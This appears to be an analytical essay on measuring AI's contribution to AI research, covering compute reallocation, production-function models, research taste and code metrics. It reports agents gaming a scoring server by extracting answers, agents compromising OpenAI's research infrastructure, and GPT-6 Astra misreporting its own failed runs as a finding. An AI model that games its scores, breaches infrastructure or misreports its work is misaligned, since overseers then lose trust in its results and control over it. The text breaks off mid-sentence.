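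Zhao and colleagues' retest contains both kinds of failure. HybridNorm broke down at nearly the same point in all three attempts, and it did so in the way earlier theory predicts for deep networks that arrange normalization as it does. Other researchers can use that result to avoid similar designs or look for a workaround. HyperConnections also failed at 3 billion parameters, but the shared code supported only part of the original design, so the failure is weak evidence against the full version, which its inventors reported worked in a much larger model.

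Steinhardt similarly distinguishes a broad approach from one version of it. A researcher who tries one version has tested a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the approach, so Steinhardt thinks a negative result deserves publication only if it comes with some insight into the cause. This standard may be too strict for a company, where reporting even an unexplained failure can keep a colleague from repeating the same run, but it is a good one for deciding whether to abandon a family of ideas.

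Faulty experiments can also produce false successes, as when the speedrun agents mistook noise for progress. The fault was subtler for Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate carefully, but Wen and colleagues found that the inventors' code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With properly shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup in models below half a billion parameters.

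## OpenAI's computing power and the limits of saved labour

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted researchers to running Astra, one of its newest models, in higher-security environments because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power it allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. This allocation had already dropped in July, when OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% in the week after the August restriction, offsetting about 85% of that week's fall.

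If Astra-class models had 100 units of compute before the restriction, the other models had about 293. Astra-class models lost 59 units and the others gained about 50, or 17.2%, so the total fell only 2%, from 393 units to 384. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes.

OpenAI's machines didn't stay idle for long after researchers lost the use of Astra. Other experiments were ready to run, or people could prepare them within days, so the number of experiments probably depended more on chips than on anyone's time. OpenAI moved its compute to other experiments much as a website team moves its engineers, who are its scarce resource, to another feature when it has to stop work on one.

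The evidence for this covers one week at one company. Teams were still adapting to the July restrictions, so the allocation to other models might have risen in August anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some work to other models, and that this fits anecdotal reports from its staff.

The figures also don't show whether research slowed down. They measure only how the restriction changed the allocation of compute, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls them a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. If an hour of compute on the replacement experiments was worth half as much as an hour on the Astra experiments, OpenAI lost 57% of the value of the work that stopped, while its total compute fell by 2%. But the loss of capability research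 could have been small, since most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

Comparisons between teams can mislead because compute moves easily from one team to another. Suppose two teams share machines that can run 100 experiments a week, and each team runs 50. The company divides machine time in proportion to the number of experiments each team submits. One team gets coding agents and submits three times as many experiments, so it now runs 75 a week and the other team runs 25. Anyone who compares the teams will conclude that agents triple throughput, but the company still runs 100 experiments a week.

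### How far labour can replace compute

How much a laboratory gains from saved labour depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r).

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is labour, *C* is experiment compute and *a* is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). If *L* and *C* both start at 1, *Y* also starts at 1.

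Let *a* be 0.5, and suppose that coding agents make a laboratory's staff as productive as ten times as many people without agents, while its experiment compute stays the same. If *r* is 1, labour can fully replace compute, and output rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5. As *r* approaches 0, the function turns into the Cobb-Douglas function from the earlier example of the researcher's week, and output rises to √10, or about 3.2. If *r* is −1, output is

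1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

More labour can only shrink the first term in the brackets, so output never exceeds 1/0.5 = 2. The same limit applies to a project in which people work for a week and then wait a week for the machines. Even if agents cut the first week to almost nothing, the second week remains, so the project can go at most twice as fast.

| Elasticity of substitution | *r* | Output with 1.6 times the labour | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
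|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 1.30 | 5.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 1 | Near 0 | 1.26 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.23 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, puts the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from about 1.4 at the start of 2026. This matches the table's 1.6 column. Even if that factor applied to all research labour, output would rise by 15% to 30% at any elasticity in the table, so modest speedups provide almost no evidence about which elasticity is right. With ten times the labour, output could rise by 19% or by 450%, depending on the elasticity.

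The elasticity also determines whether a laboratory should add labour or compute next. If *r* is −1 and labour has already risen tenfold, doubling labour raises output by a further 5%, while doubling compute raises it by 83%. A dashboard of hours saved would show an improvement only when labour doubled.

### Conflicting estimates

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill use companies' spending to estimate how much compute matters. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' spending on research inputs, and researchers for the rest. In a competitive market, each input's share of spending should equal its effect on output, so they infer that 1% more compute raises research input by about 0.67%. That leaves an exponent of 0.33 for labour, well below the 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule of thumb. Ten times the labour would multiply research input by 2.1 with an exponent of 0.33,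 compared with 3.5 with Greenblatt's.

Ho and Whitfill combine this share with growth rates. They estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while better software cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. In natural logarithms these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so the returns to research are

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

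Doubling both labour and compute would eventually make software about 1.9 times (2^0.96) as efficient. If only labour doubles, the returns (the exponent) fall to about a third of 0.96, and software becomes only about 1.25 times as efficient. AI systems that do AI research can set off ever faster progress if returns exceed 1, but progress slows if they are below 1. Some of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates exceed 1, but all of them fall below 1 when compute is fixed.

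They don't put much trust in these numbers. The calculation assumes that software improved at a constant rate, and it leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI built on. It also uses the Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity at 1 instead of estimating it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and their two specifications gave opposite results. As Ho and Whitfill describe them, labour and compute are substitutes if experiments can be any size. If useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, the two are very strong complements, so neither is much use without the other.

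The same data can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. This implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 100-fold, and experiments must grow with them. Each experiment then costs ten times as much relative to pay, yet the laboratory still runs the same number per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 0.

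Erdil and Barnett (2025), among others, warn of compute bottlenecks. In Ho and Whitfill's account of the argument, if sustained growth in research needs both labour and compute, and compute hardly grows, research output ends up proportional to compute. Adding AI researchers then makes little difference. Time can be a bottleneck too, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes.

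Compute may limit research less than this. Extra labour can save compute, for example by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping a hopeless run early. In the earlier example, the team with low-compute pilots found three times as many working ideas with the same compute. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. With *r* at −1 and ten times the labour, halving that compute raises output from 1.8 to 3.3.

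How much these savings help depends on whether small experiments predict large ones well, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ. If they do, researchers can replace a great deal of compute with thought. If experiments must match the scale of the largest models, and a laboratory uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, the share of its compute that each experiment needs never falls. The answer probably varies between kinds of research, and compute is a weaker constraint where runs are as short as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

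### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of existing data will add little, and call for experiments. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

Combining random compute budgets with different levels of AI help would test substitution more directly. Suppose agents double a researcher's effective labour, and *a* is 0.5. If *r* is −1, doubling the compute budget raises output by 50% for researchers with agents and by 33% for those without. If *r* is 1, the two figures swap. So if extra compute raises output by a larger percentage for researchers with better agents, compute and labour are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

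Heavy-tailed payoffs would make such a difference hard to detect. A laboratory could make it easier to detect by comparing budgets that differ tenfold and using problems such as the speedrun, where progress is regular. But an experiment on small models can't show how much compute is needed for research on the largest models. Ho and Whitfill note that testing this would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

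OpenAI's restriction in August changed the compute available for one kind of work at short notice, so it could have served as a rough natural experiment. OpenAI would have to compare what the affected teams discovered before and after the change, but the published figures cover only where the compute went.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

In November, OpenAI reported a survey of 101 researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 40% of staff or 30% of compute. Like Redwood Research's test of a fourfold productivity gain, the survey had people compare AI with other resources instead of estimating a speedup.

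The production function can turn these answers into an implied uplift. Suppose respondents meant that the company would produce equally much either way, and that the remaining staff would be of average ability. Let *m* be the factor by which agents multiply effective labour. Then 60% of the staff with agents can do the work of the full staff without them, so

0.6 × m = 1, and m ≈ 1.67.

This holds at any elasticity, because compute is the same on both sides.

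The answer about compute adds information about how much labour matters. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, with an exponent α on labour, it implies

1.67^α × 0.7^(1−α) = 1,

which gives α ≈ 0.41. The exponent on compute is then 0.59, at the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range. With full staff and full compute, agents would raise research output by about 23%, much less than the 67% rise in effective labour.

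But the same two answers fit other production functions equally well. If labour and compute have equal weights, *r* has to be about −0.84, an elasticity of 0.54. The gain from agents is then about 26%, almost the same as before. The two functions disagree only about larger gains:

| Effective labour, with compute fixed | Output with elasticity 1 and labour exponent 0.41 | Output with elasticity 0.54 and equal weights |
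|---|---|---|
| 1.67 times | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 2.2 |

Researchers who answered perfectly would therefore still have told OpenAI little about what happens when agents improve much further.

The two medians may come from different people, so combining them may describe nobody's view. Someone who imagines losing the least productive 40% of staff will accept a larger cut than someone who imagines losing a random 40%. Researchers used to working with agents may be reluctant to give them up for reasons other than output, and may misjudge how much agents help, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

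The answers are better evidence of how much researchers currently value agents relative to colleagues and compute. Asking the same questions every few months would show whether that changes. If researchers became willing to give up more colleagues but not more compute, that would suggest agents were replacing labour while compute remained scarce.

### Counting compute

Research laboratories need to divide their output by the computing power they used. Software teams rarely do, because running tests usually costs far less than paying engineers. OpenAI notes that its compute has grown considerably since 2025, which makes its rising number of experiments per researcher hard to interpret.

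Suppose a laboratory's software becomes 20% more efficient in one quarter and 30% more efficient in the next. The number of researchers stays the same, but they get coding agents and twice as much compute. Progress per researcher has risen by 50%, while progress per unit of compute has fallen by 25%. Neither figure isolates the effect of agents, because the first includes the gains from the extra compute and the second corrects for those gains properly only if doubling compute would double progress.

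A better method is to estimate how much the extra compute alone would have multiplied progress, and divide the total increase by that factor. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, doubling it multiplies progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Agents and all other changes then account for a factor of 1.5/1.37, a gain of about 10%. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67, compute alone would give a factor of 1.59, and the remainder is a loss of about 6%. The laboratory can't tell whether its agents helped until it has a better estimate of the exponent. The compute total should also include what the agents themselves use, as METR's budgets for the speedrun did.

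Chan and colleagues propose two related metrics: compute distribution, or how a company divides its computing power between uses, and the capital share of spending on AI research and development. They consider both relatively easy for companies to track and promising for confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Outsiders could also estimate compute distribution from public sources.

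Compute distribution would have captured the August shift, which barely changed the total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose that companies log every workload's type and GPU-hours and publish the split, so that they can slow AI progress in a way that others can check. In their example, a slowdown reduces capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers.

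A company under pressure to show a slowdown could distort such a record by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough against such pressure, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Even an accurate record would put a brilliant experiment and a useless one of the same size in the same category.

The capital share could help reveal the elasticity of substitution. Suppose each input earns what it adds to output, and labour and compute start with equal shares. If agents then multiply effective labour by ten, compute's share rises to 91% when *r* is −1, stays at 50% when *r* is near 0, and falls to 9% when *r* is 1. A rising share for experiment compute would therefore suggest that labour and compute are complements.

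That test works only if the accounts separate computing used by agents from computing used by experiments, since both run on chips. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson finds that this spending has recently been doubling about once a month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

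If a researcher costs $2,000 a day and uses $4,000 of experiment compute a day, compute accounts for two thirds of the spending. If she also uses $7,000 of agent computing a day, capital's share is 85% when the company counts agents as capital and 31% when it counts them as labour. A company that reports this share should therefore list spending on agents separately.

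## Agents on an open alignment problem and the measurement of research taste

Two experiments can take the same compute and hours even if only one is worth running. Choosing between them takes research taste, and counting compute, hours or finished work doesn't measure it. A study Anthropic published in April 2026 suggests that agents can sometimes make up for poor taste by trying many ideas. Other researchers have tried to measure taste directly by having people and models predict results, judge ideas or choose the next step in a project.

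### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study is about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one. The labels are often wrong, and the strong model has to learn from them without copying the mistakes.

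Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *S* is its accuracy with only the weak model's help. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean the strong model got about 65% of the test questions right, and a score of 0.97 would mean about 79%.

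The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. The best method reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

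The agents' score is impressive, but the comparison with people is rough. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. At the $150 an hour that METR used for the speedrun, their labor would have cost $16,800, about as much as the agents' work, before counting the researchers' computing costs. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The study doesn't show what people would achieve if they spent the same money looking for new methods.

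### What the score left out

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding questions, the agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating, so people still had to decide which results to trust.

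A method that scored high on one task also didn't always work on others. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but worsened results on coding.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested at production scale. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge was too crude. One failed transfer is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work in large models, but nobody has shown that they do.

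The score also couldn't measure whether the problem was worth solving. People chose the problem, built the data sets and wrote the scoring rule, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. People also helped choose the experiments by giving each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a score of almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97.

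### Many attempts in place of good judgment

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste, and the way the agents worked offers some support. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than when they chose ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents that weren't tied to a list could drop them after a quick test. Agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

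A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with more people. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), out of small models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Thirty agent runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

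But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and the comparison used the best one. Chen and colleagues note that this biases the agents' figure upward and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, which at their usual pace was probably at least 25 attempts. The best of a handful of human ideas therefore beat the agents' first couple of dozen on these four faults, so human judgment had some value per experiment. But each attempt took only about half an hour on one chip, so 25 of them used little compute. A laboratory can't make 25 attempts at a full-scale training run, so it has to choose well.

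The two studies' findings differ on whether the attempts need to be varied. Different starting directions helped a great deal in the April study, but in the August study Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the breadth of the agents' search and their results. On sycophancy, the agents made progress even though 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach.

### Predicting which idea will work

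If running every experiment is too expensive, it matters how well people can guess the results. Microsoft's staff did slightly worse than chance when they guessed the results of Bing's tests. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and defined the winner as the idea that did better on more benchmarks. Then they described both ideas, without the results, and asked which one had won.

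Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs about language models. About two thirds had published on their topic. The majority vote of each five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Even a panel of the best performer on each topic, picked after the results were known, was right on only 60%. The experts also didn't agree much with each other. Individual answers matched the group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins.

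A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen, Si and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 29 of the 45. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs it was right 77% of the time, up from about 52% before this training. It also reached 63.6% on ideas from an unpublished project, which it couldn't have seen. (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with data from public leaderboards.)

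The lead over the experts amounts to seven pairs, so its size is very uncertain. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each answer, far less than a researcher would before committing two months to a project. But the scoring was stricter for the models, because each was given every pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and had to be right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so untrained models that scored around 50% may have been better at the task than that figure suggests.

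The test leaves out much of research taste. It uses published papers, so most ideas that failed outright never appear in it. The person making the prediction is given two ideas to compare and doesn't have to come up with new ones. The test also counts a narrow win as much as a breakthrough, which matters a great deal if a few ideas produce most of the value.

In 99 of 100 hypothetical pairs of ideas, the better idea is worth 2 and the worse one 1. In the last pair, the better idea is worth 100 and the worse one 1. A judge who picks the better idea in 77 of the ordinary pairs but not in the last pair collects 77 × 2 + 22 + 1 = 177. A judge who picks the better idea in only 50 of the ordinary pairs but also in the last pair collects 50 × 2 + 49 + 100 = 249. The second judge has much better taste, despite an accuracy of 51% compared with the first judge's 77%.

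### Ideas before and after the work

Another way to measure taste is to have experts rate ideas, but ratings can reward ideas for sounding good. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas about language models. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

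| | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the work | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall score, before the work | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall score, after the work | 4.0 | 3.4 |

(Scores are out of 10.)

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure that reviewers used both times. It is less clear whether the AI ideas ended up worse. The final differences are significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but not if each idea does. The second approach is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

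Si and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the work. A laboratory that measured its agents' taste by asking experts to rate their proposals would therefore have overrated this agent, and might also have funded the wrong projects.

The model is old now, and the rules probably understate the potential of both kinds of idea, because researchers could change details such as the choice of data set but not the core method. In ordinary research, people often rescue a failing idea by changing it, which also takes taste.

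### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested Claude on the smaller decisions that researchers make many times a day. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

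Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, or about 17 more of the 129 moments. Because every model faced the same moments, the rise is reasonable evidence that the models improved.

Anthropic chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% isn't evidence that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and also ran the test on 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that test.

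Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moments, and that a share *x* of all decisions are detours. Its overall win rate is then

0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*),

which reaches 50% only if *x* is about 68%. If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins 24% of the time. Real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither detours nor especially strong, and Anthropic didn't report a test on those.

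The judge is a Claude model, so it may give higher scores to suggestions that resemble its own. It also has access to the path the researcher eventually took. It can identify a suggestion that leads towards the known answer, but not whether another suggestion would have led to a better discovery, because nobody carried out any of the suggestions. The test therefore rewards finding the researcher's eventual route sooner, which is useful in debugging but covers less of what matters in open-ended research.

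A model whose suggestions usually lose to a researcher's could still help her. If she can recognize which suggestions are better than her own, she can use those and ignore the rest. How much she gains depends on how well she can tell them apart, which Anthropic's test doesn't measure.

### Judgment across a whole project

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and analyzing data. Its staff grade the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify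 the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by choosing among drafts.

An example from the previous round shows how much harm poor judgment can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the experiment finished, so it would have counted as completed work by most software measures.

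On Epoch AI's tasks, a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on the grading list, and the missing items may be the hardest. Epoch AI also dropped a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping it makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but as a result its average score understates how much of the work AI has taken over.

The company's InnovationEval tests for something closer to a complete discovery. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. They compared the results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's gains after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by adapting known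 methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score.

Poor taste explains only part of this failure. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still couldn't match its results, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea. A test of complete projects measures taste and execution together, so a low score could come from a lack of either.

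### Taste as a multiplier

Forecasters need to combine taste with labor and compute in one calculation. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, treats taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. In its simplest form,

research progress = number of experiments × average value of an experiment.

Labor and compute determine the number of experiments, and taste determines their average value.

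Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a year with an average value of 1, so its progress, the number of experiments times their average value, is 100. As in the earlier example, agents multiply its effective labor by ten, compute stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The laboratory can now run about 182 experiments. If the agents choose experiments as well as people did, progress rises to 182. If they choose better and the average value rises to 1.3, progress reaches 236. But if they mostly add weak variants and the average value falls to 0.55, progress is back at 100, even though the laboratory runs 82% more experiments.

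Taste is also not subject to the limit that compute puts on labor. In this example, a 5% improvement in taste would add as much as doubling the laboratory's labor again. If compute is as scarce as this example assumes, small differences in taste matter more than large differences in coding speed.

The multiplier itself has to come from somewhere, and the prediction studies allow a rough guess. Treat a judge of ideas like the cheap test in the drug model, with a correlation of ρ between estimates and true values. The chance that the judge ranks a random pair correctly is then

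1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the angle in radians. An accuracy of 64.4% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, and an accuracy of 77% to about 0.75. Let the average idea be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and let the laboratory run whichever idea the judge likes best.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation ρ | Value of the chosen idea out of 10 | Value of the chosen idea out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
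| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Raising accuracy from 64.4% to 77% would increase the value of each experiment by about 29% with ten ideas to choose from, and by 37% with a hundred. The accuracies come from published ideas about topics the laboratory may not care about, and real payoffs probably have a heavier tail, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate any company's taste.

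Volume can also replace taste when tests require few resources and their results are trustworthy. A laboratory that reliably tests all ten ideas and keeps the best gets an average value of 2.5 with no foresight, compared with 2.2 from a judge with 77% accuracy, but it must run ten experiments instead of one. The agents in the April and August studies took roughly this approach.

The simple formula leaves out this connection between taste and the number of experiments. A laboratory that has 100 ideas and runs the ten most promising can gain a lot from choosing well. If it can run all 100, the order hardly matters. Running more experiments also means testing less promising ideas, so multiplying a large gain in throughput by an unchanged level of taste would overstate progress.

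### A lasting advantage or one more skill

People who expect taste to remain a human strength can point out that models do worst where the choice is most open. Models scored high when someone else had set the goal, but struggled with Epoch AI's open-ended tasks. This may be because important choices produce little training data. A model can learn from thousands of half-hour experiments, but a laboratory chooses a research direction only a few times a year, may wait years for the result, and never learns how the rejected directions would have turned out. Anthropic calls taste and judgment an area of human advantage "for now". It also considers a future in which more compute and data can't produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

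The opposite view is that models fail at taste for a while and then get good at it, as they did with explaining jokes. The strongest evidence is that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 52% to 77% after training on 6,000 past results. Agents could supply far more data of this kind. Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that people usually publish only what worked, while agents record every failed attempt by default, and that later agents could learn from these records. The human standard may also be lower than researchers think, given how the experts did on the 45 pairs. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic argues, models may be able to speed it up considerably without the rarer kind of judgment.

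The two views mostly disagree about whether skill at small, quickly tested choices carries over to large ones. The evidence for learning comes almost entirely from small choices, such as the next step in a session or the better of two described methods. None of these studies measures how well models or people pick the right problem for a team to spend a year on, so both the size of the human advantage and how long it will last are uncertain.

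Companies could begin to find out by recording predictions before their expensive runs. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast whether a method will work before anyone tries it. If both researchers and models made such forecasts, a company could compare them with the results, giving more weight to the runs with the most at stake. It would also have to test some ideas that both had rejected, or it would never discover the good ones they missed.

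## Anthropic's code counts, staff survey and automation index

During 2026 Anthropic published three main measures of how much AI contributes to its own research: how much code its staff merge, a survey of how much more they produce with AI, and an index of how much of the work its Claude models lead. None of them measures how much AI multiplies the pace of progress, and people who try to calculate that multiplier disagree by a factor of ten about how much researcher uplift would double the pace.

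### From 8 times the code to 45 times

Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Anthropic calls the factor of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

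The count also includes work that nobody would have done by hand. In April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would never have spent that time on the fixes, so it didn't save four years of work. The value of the fixes is the benefit of having fewer errors, which neither the four-year estimate nor the number of lines measures.

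Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports a much larger figure from later in the year. Anthropic's October securities filing put the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures seem to count the same thing, since both are daily amounts per engineer relative to 2024 and Anthropic's chart of the earlier figures also describes them as code contributed.

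The jump from 8 to 45 doesn't fit the earlier trend. Kwa gives factors of 2.5, 5.8 and 8 for three consecutive quarters, starting with the last quarter of 2025. That is an average growth of 1.8 times per quarter, and another quarter at that rate would bring the factor to about 14. Either newer agents caused a sudden leap, or the filing counts more kinds of code. Anthropic's two figures for Claude's share of code already differ in this way. The figure of more than 80% covers lines merged to production, while the 90% or more that its leaders have mentioned includes scripts and experimental code.

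Claude's share in the filing is another reason not to divide 45 by 8 and conclude that engineers' output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. If Claude wrote 90% of an amount 45 times the 2024 level, the other 10% is still 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024, though the remainder may be smaller because the share was "over" 90%. Engineers who now mostly direct agents are unlikely to type several times as much as they used to. In the earlier count, the lines not credited to Claude included automatically generated code and some of Claude's code that the tracking had missed.

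### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa estimates the researcher uplift implied by the eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the two are strong complements, researchers move their hours away from coding, so eight times as much code means that agents have made coding more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a speedup of about 5 is enough to produce the same amount of code.

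Kwa shows that this is a coincidence of size. The effects cancel when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of *e*), and 8 happens to be close. His formulas are

U = [0.5*g*^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = *g*^σ / U^(σ−1),

where *U* is researcher uplift, *M* is the increase in code output, *g* is the speedup on coding and σ is the elasticity. At an *M* of 45 they give very different answers for different elasticities:

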